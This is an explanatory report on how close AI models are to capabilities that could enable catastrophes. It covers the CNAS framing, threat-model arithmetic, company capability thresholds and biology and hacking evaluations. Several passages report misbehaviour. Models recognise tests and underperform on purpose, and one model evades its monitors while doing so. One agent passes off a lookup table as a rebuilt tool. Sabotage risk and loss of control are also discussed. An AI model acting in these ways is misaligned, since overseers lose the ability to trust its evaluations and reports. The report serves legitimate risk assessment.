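# Near-term AI capabilities that could enable catastrophes, and how close they are

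## The claim and the terms it uses

A terrorist group might use artificial intelligence (AI) to help develop a biological weapon. A trading system or a military command network might fail because someone built AI into it too early. Some researchers also fear that AI could end human civilization or the human species. Governments and companies took up these worries after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within about a year, OpenAI had a team for catastrophic risks, its rival Anthropic had a policy for them, and 28 countries had affirmed in the Bletchley Declaration that AI could do "catastrophic" harm.

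In *Catalyzing Crisis* (June 2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separated catastrophic risk from existential risk and urged national security officials to attend to the first. They thought public discussion had split between harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, and arguments about extinction, which made the dangers in between easy to miss. Part of their case was that the capabilities that could enable AI catastrophes are "closer to development" than those that would be of concern for existential risk.

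Their other reasons were that catastrophic risks are less speculative and that many are variants of dangers the US government already treats as high priorities, such as nuclear escalation and biological attack. In its press release for the report, CNAS (2024) went further and described catastrophic risks as "more likely" than existential ones. That is different from claiming they are closer, because a capability may exist for years without anyone using it to do harm, and a test of what a model can do doesn't measure the probability that somebody will try. Evidence about AI models bears most directly on the claim about closeness. Whether a nearer risk is also more pressing needs a separate argument.

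### A scale of crises

Drexel and Withers rank crises by how well a state can respond to them. Local authorities can handle an emergency, and regional authorities can handle a disaster. A catastrophe calls for the highest level of state response, but its effects are still "initially unmanageable or mismanaged" and cause large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. Catastrophic risk and existential risk are the chances of these last two kinds of event.

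Disaster researchers made similar distinctions earlier. E. L. Quarantelli, who founded the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, explained his in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay written for the Social Science Research Council after Hurricane Katrina. A bad road accident is an emergency, which local police and ambulance crews can handle. Quarantelli considered the 1985 Mexico City earthquake a major disaster. It destroyed less than two percent of the city's housing, people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives, and life in many neighboring areas went on almost normally. Katrina was a catastrophe. Floodwater covered 80 percent of New Orleans and put many of the responders' own workplaces out of action, and the wrecked towns of southern Mississippi got no help from the city, where they would normally have looked for it. No existential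 event has ever befallen humanity, so an example has to be hypothetical, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Congress lists asteroid and comet impacts among "global catastrophic and existential threats" in the U.S. Code.

On this scale, an event's classification depends on how well a country copes as well as on the physical damage. An outbreak that would be a disaster in a country with good hospitals and candid officials might be a catastrophe in one without them. Drexel and Withers think AI catastrophes are unusually likely to start in China, partly because, in their view, its government is speeding up AI development, has a record of mishandling crises and censors information about accidents. They also argue that AI can weaken a state's ability to cope by degrading the public information people rely on in a crisis. AI might then turn a disaster into a catastrophe without having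 caused the original event.

The catastrophe level also covers a very wide range of harm, from Hurricane Katrina to a nuclear exchange or a pandemic that kills many millions without ending civilization. Evidence that AI could help someone cause harm on the scale of Katrina is weak evidence that it could help someone cause such a pandemic.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 added stricter definitions of both kinds of risk to the U.S. Code. A global catastrophic risk has to involve significant harm to civilization "at the global scale", which rules out Katrina, and existential risk means extinction only. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, puts catastrophic and existential risks in a single category, which Drexel and Withers warned against. It ranks three other categories as more pressing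 at present: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, and critical systems. It leaves out military uses. This ranking conflicts with the CNAS position less than the category names suggest, because much of what Drexel and Withers call catastrophic, such as an attack on infrastructure, would probably fall under misuse or critical systems.

### Where the danger comes from

Drexel and Withers give three main examples of an AI catastrophe: faster production of biological weapons, a financial meltdown started by AI trading, and an accidental weapons exchange that starts in a command and control system that uses AI. They argue that past incidents in finance, biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and nuclear command hint at what AI might cause, but they do not forecast any of the three examples.

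They trace the danger to four sources. One is new capabilities. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would substantially help cause a catastrophe. Developers may not know that a model has one, because some abilities appear unexpectedly as models improve and others go unnoticed until a user finds them. Another source is technical failure. A system may pursue a badly specified goal, misjudge its own certainty, or fail when an adversary feeds it misleading inputs. Technical failure also includes loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop them.

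The remaining two sources lie mostly outside the model. One is the integration of AI into complex systems. Staff may trust the AI too much and lose the skill to work without it, and if the parts of a system depend tightly on each other, a fault in one can spread before anyone steps in. The other is the conditions of AI development, in which companies and states compete, some have poor safety cultures, and safety research gets too little money. Drexel and Withers think a catastrophe would most probably come from several of these problems at once.

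This list makes the claim about closeness harder to test, because a bank or an army can connect a model to something dangerous without the model becoming more capable. A market crash or a weapons accident may require only a decision to deploy an existing system, and a mediocre system could be more dangerous in that role than an excellent one.

Loss of control raises a different difficulty because Drexel and Withers count it among the sources of catastrophe, but it is also central to fears of extinction. If the same ability underlies both risks, it cannot be closer for one than for the other. The comparison must then rest on abilities that only an existential event would require, or on how much more of the same ability such an event would require.

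### The baseline of 2024

Most recent AI, including chatbots, relies on deep learning, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Drexel and Withers judged that, as of mid-2024, such systems did not "directly alter" the risk of catastrophe, or at least not by much in "any one domain". Work to build AI into high-risk fields had mostly just begun. They found this reassuring because government and industry still had time to steer that work, but they warned that some of the risks might become real soon.

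The claim is carefully worded, and its qualifications matter when comparing it with later evidence. "Directly" allows for indirect effects, such as worse public information, and "any one domain" allows for small changes that add up across several. The claim also includes the qualifier "at least not in any obvious ways".

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025 in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. They found that several developers had been unable to rule out that their new models could help novices (people with little or no training in the field) develop biological or chemical weapons. The developers released these models in 2025 with additional safeguards, which are measures that stop or detect harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters or limits on access.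 They also found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were using AI in their cyber operations.

Neither finding shows whether the 2024 baseline still holds. A developer that cannot rule out that its AI could give dangerous help has not shown that it can, and a hacker who uses AI may only be speeding up an attack that would have happened anyway. Classifying findings like these requires a more precise definition of "close".

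### Four steps toward a dangerous capability

A capability seldom arrives all at once. It makes sense to ask how far along it is, and four steps are worth keeping apart.

At the first step, a model can supply the relevant facts, answering questions about virology, chemistry or software security that would otherwise take an expert, someone professionally trained in the field. Researchers usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks used to compare AI models with each other or with people. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems already match or exceed experts on standardized tests in a range of professional and scientific subjects. Carrying out the work takes more than knowing the facts, however. Laboratory work in particular depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in text.

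At the second step, the model measurably helps people. This help is called uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet alone. A model that only repeats what a patient person could find with a search engine gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Uplift for novices could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack, while uplift for experts could make a few already capable people more dangerous.

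At the third step, the model does the work alone, as an agent. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Hacking suits agents because most of the work happens on computers. An agent could not make a biological weapon alone, because even if it planned everything, somebody would still have to do the physical work in a laboratory. Where an agent can do the whole job, a shortage of skilled people no longer limits how many attacks a group can attempt.

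The fourth step is for this to happen outside tests, against real targets, with defenders who react and obstacles that test designers didn't anticipate. Safeguards matter most at this step because they limit how much of a model's capability its users can access. They are weakest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers cannot recall these models after release, their safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run them unmonitored. A capability in an open-weight model is therefore closer to real use than the same capability in a model that its developer keeps behind filters or has not released.

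These steps can happen out of order. A criminal can profit from AI help long before any agent can carry out a whole attack, and an agent may complete an attack in a test that no criminal ever repeats. Real use is also not in itself a catastrophe, since most crimes committed with AI will be far less harmful. Developers and governments that set capability thresholds, the levels of danger at which they say stronger safeguards are needed, have to decide which of these steps should count toward a threshold.

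Different kinds of evidence fit different steps. Benchmarks show what a model knows. Trials measure uplift by giving AI to one group and withholding it from another. Tests of agents show what a model can do by itself in a controlled setting. Incident records show real-world events that somebody noticed and reported. Past accidents with automation show how people and machines fail together. Forecasts and surveys show what informed people expect.

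Tests can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release results often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness because tests do not capture the full complexity of real tasks, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) thought benchmarks were a poor basis for judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, operate on its own for long periods, or shape military outcomes.

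*Safety Takes a Back Seat* presents a survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology. Of the respondents, 61 percent put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pushing for US leadership in AI. This figure depends on both how likely respondents think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. A respondent who expects a 1 percent chance and would tolerate 0.5 percent counts the same as one who expects a 30 percent chance and would tolerate 20 percent.

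## Which capabilities are thought dangerous, and at what level

Analysts use threat modelling to decide which capabilities are dangerous before models are tested for them. They start from a harm, such as a deliberately started epidemic, and work backward through what a person would need to know, obtain and do to cause it. Then they ask which of those steps an AI model could make easier. Threat modelling can give reasons to think that a capability would matter if a model had it, but testing is needed to find out whether any model does.

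### The arithmetic of a threat model

Much of a threat model consists of multiplying four factors: how many people want to cause the harm (intent), what share of them can get hold of a capable enough model (access), how likely the model's help is to be good enough (capability), and the remaining obstacles. For a biological weapon, these obstacles include getting materials, doing the laboratory work and not getting caught.

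An example with invented numbers shows how the factors interact. Suppose 200 people a year would attempt a mass-casualty biological attack if they thought they could manage it. Half of them can get a capable model without working safeguards, and for half of those the model's help is good enough. If one in 10,000 of the people who get that far overcomes all the other obstacles, the expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. A model whose help was always good enough would only double that, to one every 100 years, because the other obstacles would still stop almost everyone. But if the share of people who overcome those obstacles rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the original rate would rise to one attack every two years.

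People who agree about what a model can do may therefore disagree widely about the risk. Skeptics usually point to the remaining obstacles, while people who are more worried reply that the factors aren't independent, because a better model might coach people through the obstacles and news of its abilities might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. But some attacks would have happened without AI, so they shouldn't count toward its contribution. Nobody has good data on intent or on the last factor, because the events are so rare.

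The same rarity makes threat models hard to prove wrong. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to make theirs more testable in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center. They looked for specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that might contribute to a first major attack using AI, whether by hacking or with biological or chemical weapons. They then made nine falsifiable predictions about how it may occur. Such predictions can test whether an analyst understands how an attack could happen, but they are less useful for estimating its probability.

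### What the companies count as dangerous

Several developers have turned their threat models into capability thresholds. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its ninth, took effect on July 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

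The companies plan for different sizes of harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems, which is a much higher bar than the CNAS definition of a catastrophe. OpenAI plans for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is closer to the lower end of the CNAS definition.

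In biology and chemistry, Anthropic and OpenAI both separate known weapons from new ones. A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's High level is much like CB-1. It covers help to "novices", by which OpenAI means anyone with basic relevant training, so a model could reach this level and still be of little use to someone with no training. In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind emphasized resources instead of education, asking whether a model would help actors with low or medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

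The upper thresholds concern new weapons. Anthropic's, CB-2, applies to a model that can substitute for experts so scarce that there might be only hundreds in the world. With its help, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could develop and use a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process with laboratory equipment and no human help.

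A footnote to CB-2 sets the baseline for comparison as a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline is fixed, small improvements add up from one model to the next. If a developer instead compared each new model with the previous one, or with a rival's, every improvement could look small and no model would ever cross the threshold.

For hacking, OpenAI's High level covers models that remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds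 of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold was broader and covered any model that helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale.

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, though the company still restricts its models' use for it. Outsiders therefore have no published level against which to check the company's decisions about hacking.

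All three companies list AI research because automating it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner, though it would hurt nobody directly. OpenAI sets its High threshold at the equivalent of giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024, and its Critical threshold at fully automated research. Anthropic has one threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed. The doubling must plausibly be due to automation, and further acceleration must be likely.

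None of these thresholds covers a market crash started by trading systems or an accidental exchange of weapons, which are two of the three main examples Drexel and Withers give of an AI catastrophe. The closest is another Anthropic threshold, for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside AI companies and perhaps later in governments. The omission is understandable because those dangers come more from how AI is deployed than from what it can do, but much of the CNAS argument would still apply even if a system were rated below every threshold.

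Company thresholds also fit general-purpose models better than specialized biological tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins. Many of these tools come from university laboratories that have no comparable safety framework. Bengio and colleagues reported that only 3 percent of 375 surveyed biological AI tools had any safeguards. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, argues that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in these tools, and that current rules can't respond to a new hazard in close to real time. It proposes "if-then" thresholds, under which a tool that gains a specified hazardous capability triggers a policy response agreed on beforehand. It also recommends some earlier actions to prepare for advances that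 have not happened yet. Thresholds for biological tools need to differ somewhat from those for chatbots, because the tools' users may already be experts.

### Where the latest models stand

OpenAI published its ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in a system card, the report a developer issues with a model on its tests and safeguards. Mowshowitz quotes those ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic published its ratings for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model, in its *System Card* (2026).

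| Model and date | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, November 2026) | High | Critical | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI, November 2026) | High | Critical | Below High |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached | No threshold | Below the threshold |

Google assesses its models against its own capability levels. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) treats hacking separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

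The table's cells are only roughly comparable across companies. High and CB-1 are similar in biology, but OpenAI's High for AI research is a far lower bar than Anthropic's threshold, so Astra's rating doesn't show that it is better at research than Claude. The pattern within each row is more informative. By OpenAI's account, hacking is the most advanced of these capabilities. In biology, both companies think their models can help people with some training make known weapons. Neither thinks its models can replace the rare experts needed to make new ones, though Anthropic holds this view "with some uncertainty".

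This gives the CNAS claim some support. If the ratings are right, the capability factor has risen since mid-2024 in two of the fields that worried Drexel and Withers. However, the ratings do not cover intent, and they cover the remaining obstacles only partly.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because they could not rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the capability threshold that would require them.

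Developers assess a dangerous capability by trying to rule it out, starting with tests that are easier than the dangerous task itself. If a model fails questions that any weapons maker would have to answer, it presumably can't guide someone through making a weapon. If it passes, these tests can't show whether it has the capability. Direct proof would require people with little training to make a real weapon with the model's help, an experiment nobody should run. Trials with harmless stand-ins can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

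When a developer says "we cannot rule it out", it has lost its evidence of safety without gaining equally strong evidence of danger. Adding safeguards then is a reasonable precaution, because proof of the danger might come only from an attack. A skeptic would reply that in biology, developers can stay in this position for years, with each new model making the danger seem greater but none providing decisive evidence of it.

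Uncertainty about hacking capabilities can clear up much faster. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. By September 3, it had concluded that the model did have them, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level. This speed is partly because a tester can let a model attack isolated computer systems and see whether it gets in.

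AI research falls somewhere between the two. When Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. But it wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

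Even ruling out a dangerous capability has become less reliable. It assumes that a model that fails a test couldn't have passed it, which would be false if the model recognized the test and deliberately did badly. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors detecting it.

### How access changes the risk

Users of the same model may get very different help from it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in June, introduced one underlying model at two levels of access. Anyone could use Fable, but a less capable model answered instead on certain sensitive topics, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for version 5.2, and organizations doing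 beneficial work in cyberdefense or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In June 2026 the US government also issued an export-control directive on two Anthropic models, so companies no longer decide alone who gets access.

In the arithmetic above, these measures reduce the access factor but not the capability factor. They work only if users don't get around the safeguards and nobody steals the model. Which failure is worse depends on the threat. In a 2025 note to its policy, Anthropic reasoned that the danger from people with basic training came from large numbers of them using an unguarded model, and that a general way around the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. For new weapons, the concern is instead a few well-funded groups, so security against theft matters more.

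None of this works for open-weight models, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best of them trail the best closed models by less than a year. So a capability that one company keeps behind filters today will probably be available without them fairly soon. If the lag in hacking were six months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by about March 2027, and OpenAI's ratings and access programs would then make little difference.

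That date is only an illustration. The gap in general ability may not hold for a specific dangerous skill, particularly if open-weight developers remove the relevant material from the training data. Large models are also expensive to run, even when the files are free. The delay also helps defenders somewhat, because they can use the restricted models to find and fix software flaws before attackers have anything as good. A head start helps less in biology, because a government can't fix human vulnerability to disease the way a company fixes software. Bengio and colleagues considered it an open question whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cybersecurity.

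As capabilities spread, any one developer can also promise less. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what rivals did. In February 2026 it dropped that approach, and it now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument about the others.

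### Who judges the judges

The companies write their own thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has crossed the line. They also lose money if a finding delays a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 framework, expresses moderate concern about where OpenAI set its thresholds, especially for hacking. It also objects that the framework contained almost nothing about the tests and did not yet specify a response to Critical capabilities.

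When Astra approached the Critical level in August 2026, OpenAI had to work out much of its response as it went. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI also promised to revise its framework. It released Astra sixteen days after publishing that account. It seems fair to read this both as evidence that a threshold led a company to make a real sacrifice and as evidence that even the highest rating delays a release only briefly.

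Developers can also change thresholds as models approach them. Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for AI research in July. Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic explained that it wanted to capture the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration and had found this difficult to define. That is a sensible reason, but Anthropic benefits from having narrowed its own threshold. Anthropic thinks third parties would ideally decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate, but under its current policy, its chief executive and one other officer normally decide.

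The companies' best reply is that outsiders now test the models too, and their results have largely agreed with the companies' ratings. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's low estimate of the research risk from Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's models through its hardest simulated network attack. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed every test, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model to which OpenAI had given a lower hacking rating, High, failed them all.

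Outside testers can also change what a company releases. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, describes an early variant of the model that rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests when its external filters were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed, but OpenAI had been about to rely on one layer of protection instead of the previous two.

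Outside testing answers part of the criticism, because it makes it harder for a company to misreport what its model can do, and SecureBio found a weakness in time for OpenAI to fix it. But SecureBio had eighteen days between first getting access and delivering its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days after that. The testers could advise OpenAI but could not set the threshold or stop the release.

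## Tests of AI models on biology and chemistry

Most tests of AI in biology and chemistry don't study people using the model. The model answers questions, reads laboratory data, writes software or directs laboratory equipment, and testers compare its results with those of experts or earlier models. These tests are cheap enough to repeat with every release, so they show how fast capabilities are changing. They don't measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do.

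### What the models know

The best-known early result came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, published in April 2025. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialties. Scientists mostly learn troubleshooting by doing lab work, so the result suggested that models had learned more practical knowledge than textbooks contain.

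Scores have since risen. SecureBio measured about 61 percent for an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, against an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. The model did equally well on a revised test that makes it harder to reach the right answer by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its score. However, it scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in the model's biological capabilities.

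Virologists who get nearly four in five of these questions wrong still run successful experiments, because in a laboratory they can look again, try something else or ask a colleague. A model that scores nearly three times as high is therefore not three times as good at virology. SecureBio also left out questions the model refused to answer, so its scores measure the model's knowledge, and OpenAI's filters may keep the public from getting much of it.

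The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each on biology and chemistry and gave them to models and to people with PhDs or similar experience. In biology, these experts scored 38 percent, and by 2025 the best models scored roughly 61 percent. Models also began to write feasible plans for complex experiments in late 2024, and the institute confirmed some of these plans in a laboratory. But the models struggled to finish a common DNA design task, even when they could find all the information it required.

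### Judging what to try next

Research also takes judgment about which experiments are worth doing. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs, tests this judgment with 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics. A model receives the records a laboratory had at the time and must commit to a next step. The benchmark scores its answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent.

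The laboratory's decision wasn't necessarily the best one, so a model could lose points for a sensible alternative. Still, the models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed they had the knowledge to do so. Experts can often supply such a hint and novices usually can't, which suggests that current models may help experts more than novices with open-ended research.

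OpenAI's LifeSciBench is much larger, with 750 research tasks. According to LabCritics' *LifeSciBench*, OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1 percent of the tasks, up from 25.7 percent for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes three newer tests of research ability, all exploratory. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, collected the company's descriptions of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

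Bio-Probe tests how well a model predicts experimental results. Seven academics gave OpenAI 21 results that they had not yet made public. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It can't have memorized the answers, which is an advantage over most benchmarks. But 21 results are so few that, if each counted as one yes-or-no question, random guessing would get 14 or more right about one time in ten.

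In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent a computational method, such as one that predicts how stable a protein is. OpenAI measures how accurately the method predicts results the model hasn't seen, and grades its novelty separately because an accurate method may be a copy of an existing one. OpenAI runs the test out of concern that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

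The third test, from Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work. The model had to design genetic changes to three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without further guidance once it had started. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, so the test leaves out many of the obstacles that a small group working in secret would face. OpenAI also has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result, so for now the test can be used to compare models but not to determine whether any of them is dangerous.

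In a separate exercise, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would come up with sensitive information about existing or new biological threats. They found that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into original ones. This was the model's clearest weakness, and it fits OpenAI's decision not to rate the model Critical in biology. However, the experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialized knowledge and is still looking for an idea. The Critical level is partly about experts, who might already have an idea and want help developing it, and the exercise provides little evidence of how useful the model would be to them.

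### Laboratory data and real equipment

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on November 6, 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench to test models on the messier images scientists mostly see at work, rather than the clean ones they choose for their papers. OpenAI and Ligo, which designs enzymes, built the benchmark from 100 routine tasks in real experiments. The model gets raw images and instrument readings and has to interpret them, notice errors and decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

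GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7 percent of the available points, compared with 43.8 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese article about AI in the laboratory. Astra's mistakes were often basic. In one task it missed some bacterial colonies in a photograph and counted empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12 percent too high. In another it saw the difference between two patterns but matched them to the wrong experiments, so it picked the wrong colony. OpenAI cautioned that the higher score doesn't mean the model's judgment is reliable in a laboratory.

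Two days later, a group of universities and laboratories released AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), which connects models to real equipment. Seven models ran 4,079 physical experiments in automated laboratories, including ones in Sydney and Singapore. Most of the tasks were harmless solution chemistry, such as mixing liquids to match a target color, usually with only 12 tries. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 on such tasks in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. In the hardest mixing task, none of 54 attempts met the standard.

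In some runs, a hidden fault also caused the equipment to start dispensing slightly wrong amounts of liquid. The models got back on target in 12 of the 20 runs the fault affected. In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, saw that the result had changed and correctly concluded that something in the system was different. But it kept mixing data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Gemini, which had the best score for optimizing real experiments, did not recover in any of its three runs.

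These results are a reason not to read too much into simulated laboratory work, including the Sequitur test. The gap between simulated and physical performance may be smaller for the newest models. DeepTech reports a nearly perfect simulated optimization score of 96.53 for GPT-6 Astra, but no score for physical experiments. Matching colors is also not very similar to growing cells. Still, a model that can plan an experiment perfectly may do poorly when the equipment is imperfect and each attempt uses up resources.

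A model can be useful for protein design even if most of its designs fail. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes how OpenAI's general-purpose models designed new proteins through reasoning and code, a job that usually takes specialized biological tools. Laboratory tests found signs that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to each of five intended targets. OpenAI put the overall success rate at 11% (UA.News, November 2026, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*).

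An 11 percent success rate is low for a single design but quite good for a laboratory that can test many. If each design had an independent 11 percent chance, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90 percent of the time. In practice, some targets are harder than others, and a protein that attaches to its target may still do nothing useful. Specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the result doesn't show that a general-purpose model can replace them. People also needed a working laboratory to find out which designs succeeded.

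Automation can take over some of that physical work. DeepTech describes an earlier project in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 recipes for making proteins outside living cells and cut production costs by about 40 percent. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. But AutoDNA, an automated laboratory that *Nature* featured in 2026, still needed people for part of the work.

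Automated laboratories remove some of the need for people with laboratory skills, but a terrorist group would find one hard to build. If the group used a commercial one instead, the owner would have a chance to notice what it was doing. How much protection this gives depends on whether owners check their customers and their customers' experiments.

### Rebuilding restricted tools

Some developers of specialized biological tools publish a description but keep the code private, either to protect a product or to prevent misuse. This offers little protection if a coding agent can rebuild the tool from the description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested whether agents can do this. Four agents had the training data for three tools, either the full paper about the tool or only its abstract, and 12 hours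 on a single graphics processor without internet access. The score was the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's.

The agents matched the simplest tool, whose code had never been public, even after seeing only the abstract. On the tool of middle complexity, the best agent slightly exceeded the original's score with the abstract alone and beat it by more with the full paper. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to, but it had built a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a tool that could generate new ones. Attempts cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

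SecureBio has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way. Without safeguards, the model scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent across the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup table is a reason to be cautious about these scores, because a high score doesn't by itself prove that an agent rebuilt the tool.

Several limits of the test make the results less alarming. The researchers tested only selected functions of each tool and scored each on one main measure, so a rebuilt tool could match the original's score and still be worse overall. They also found moderate evidence that some agents remembered material about the two public tools from their training. The agents can't have succeeded with the private tool by remembering its code, though they may have seen its paper before.

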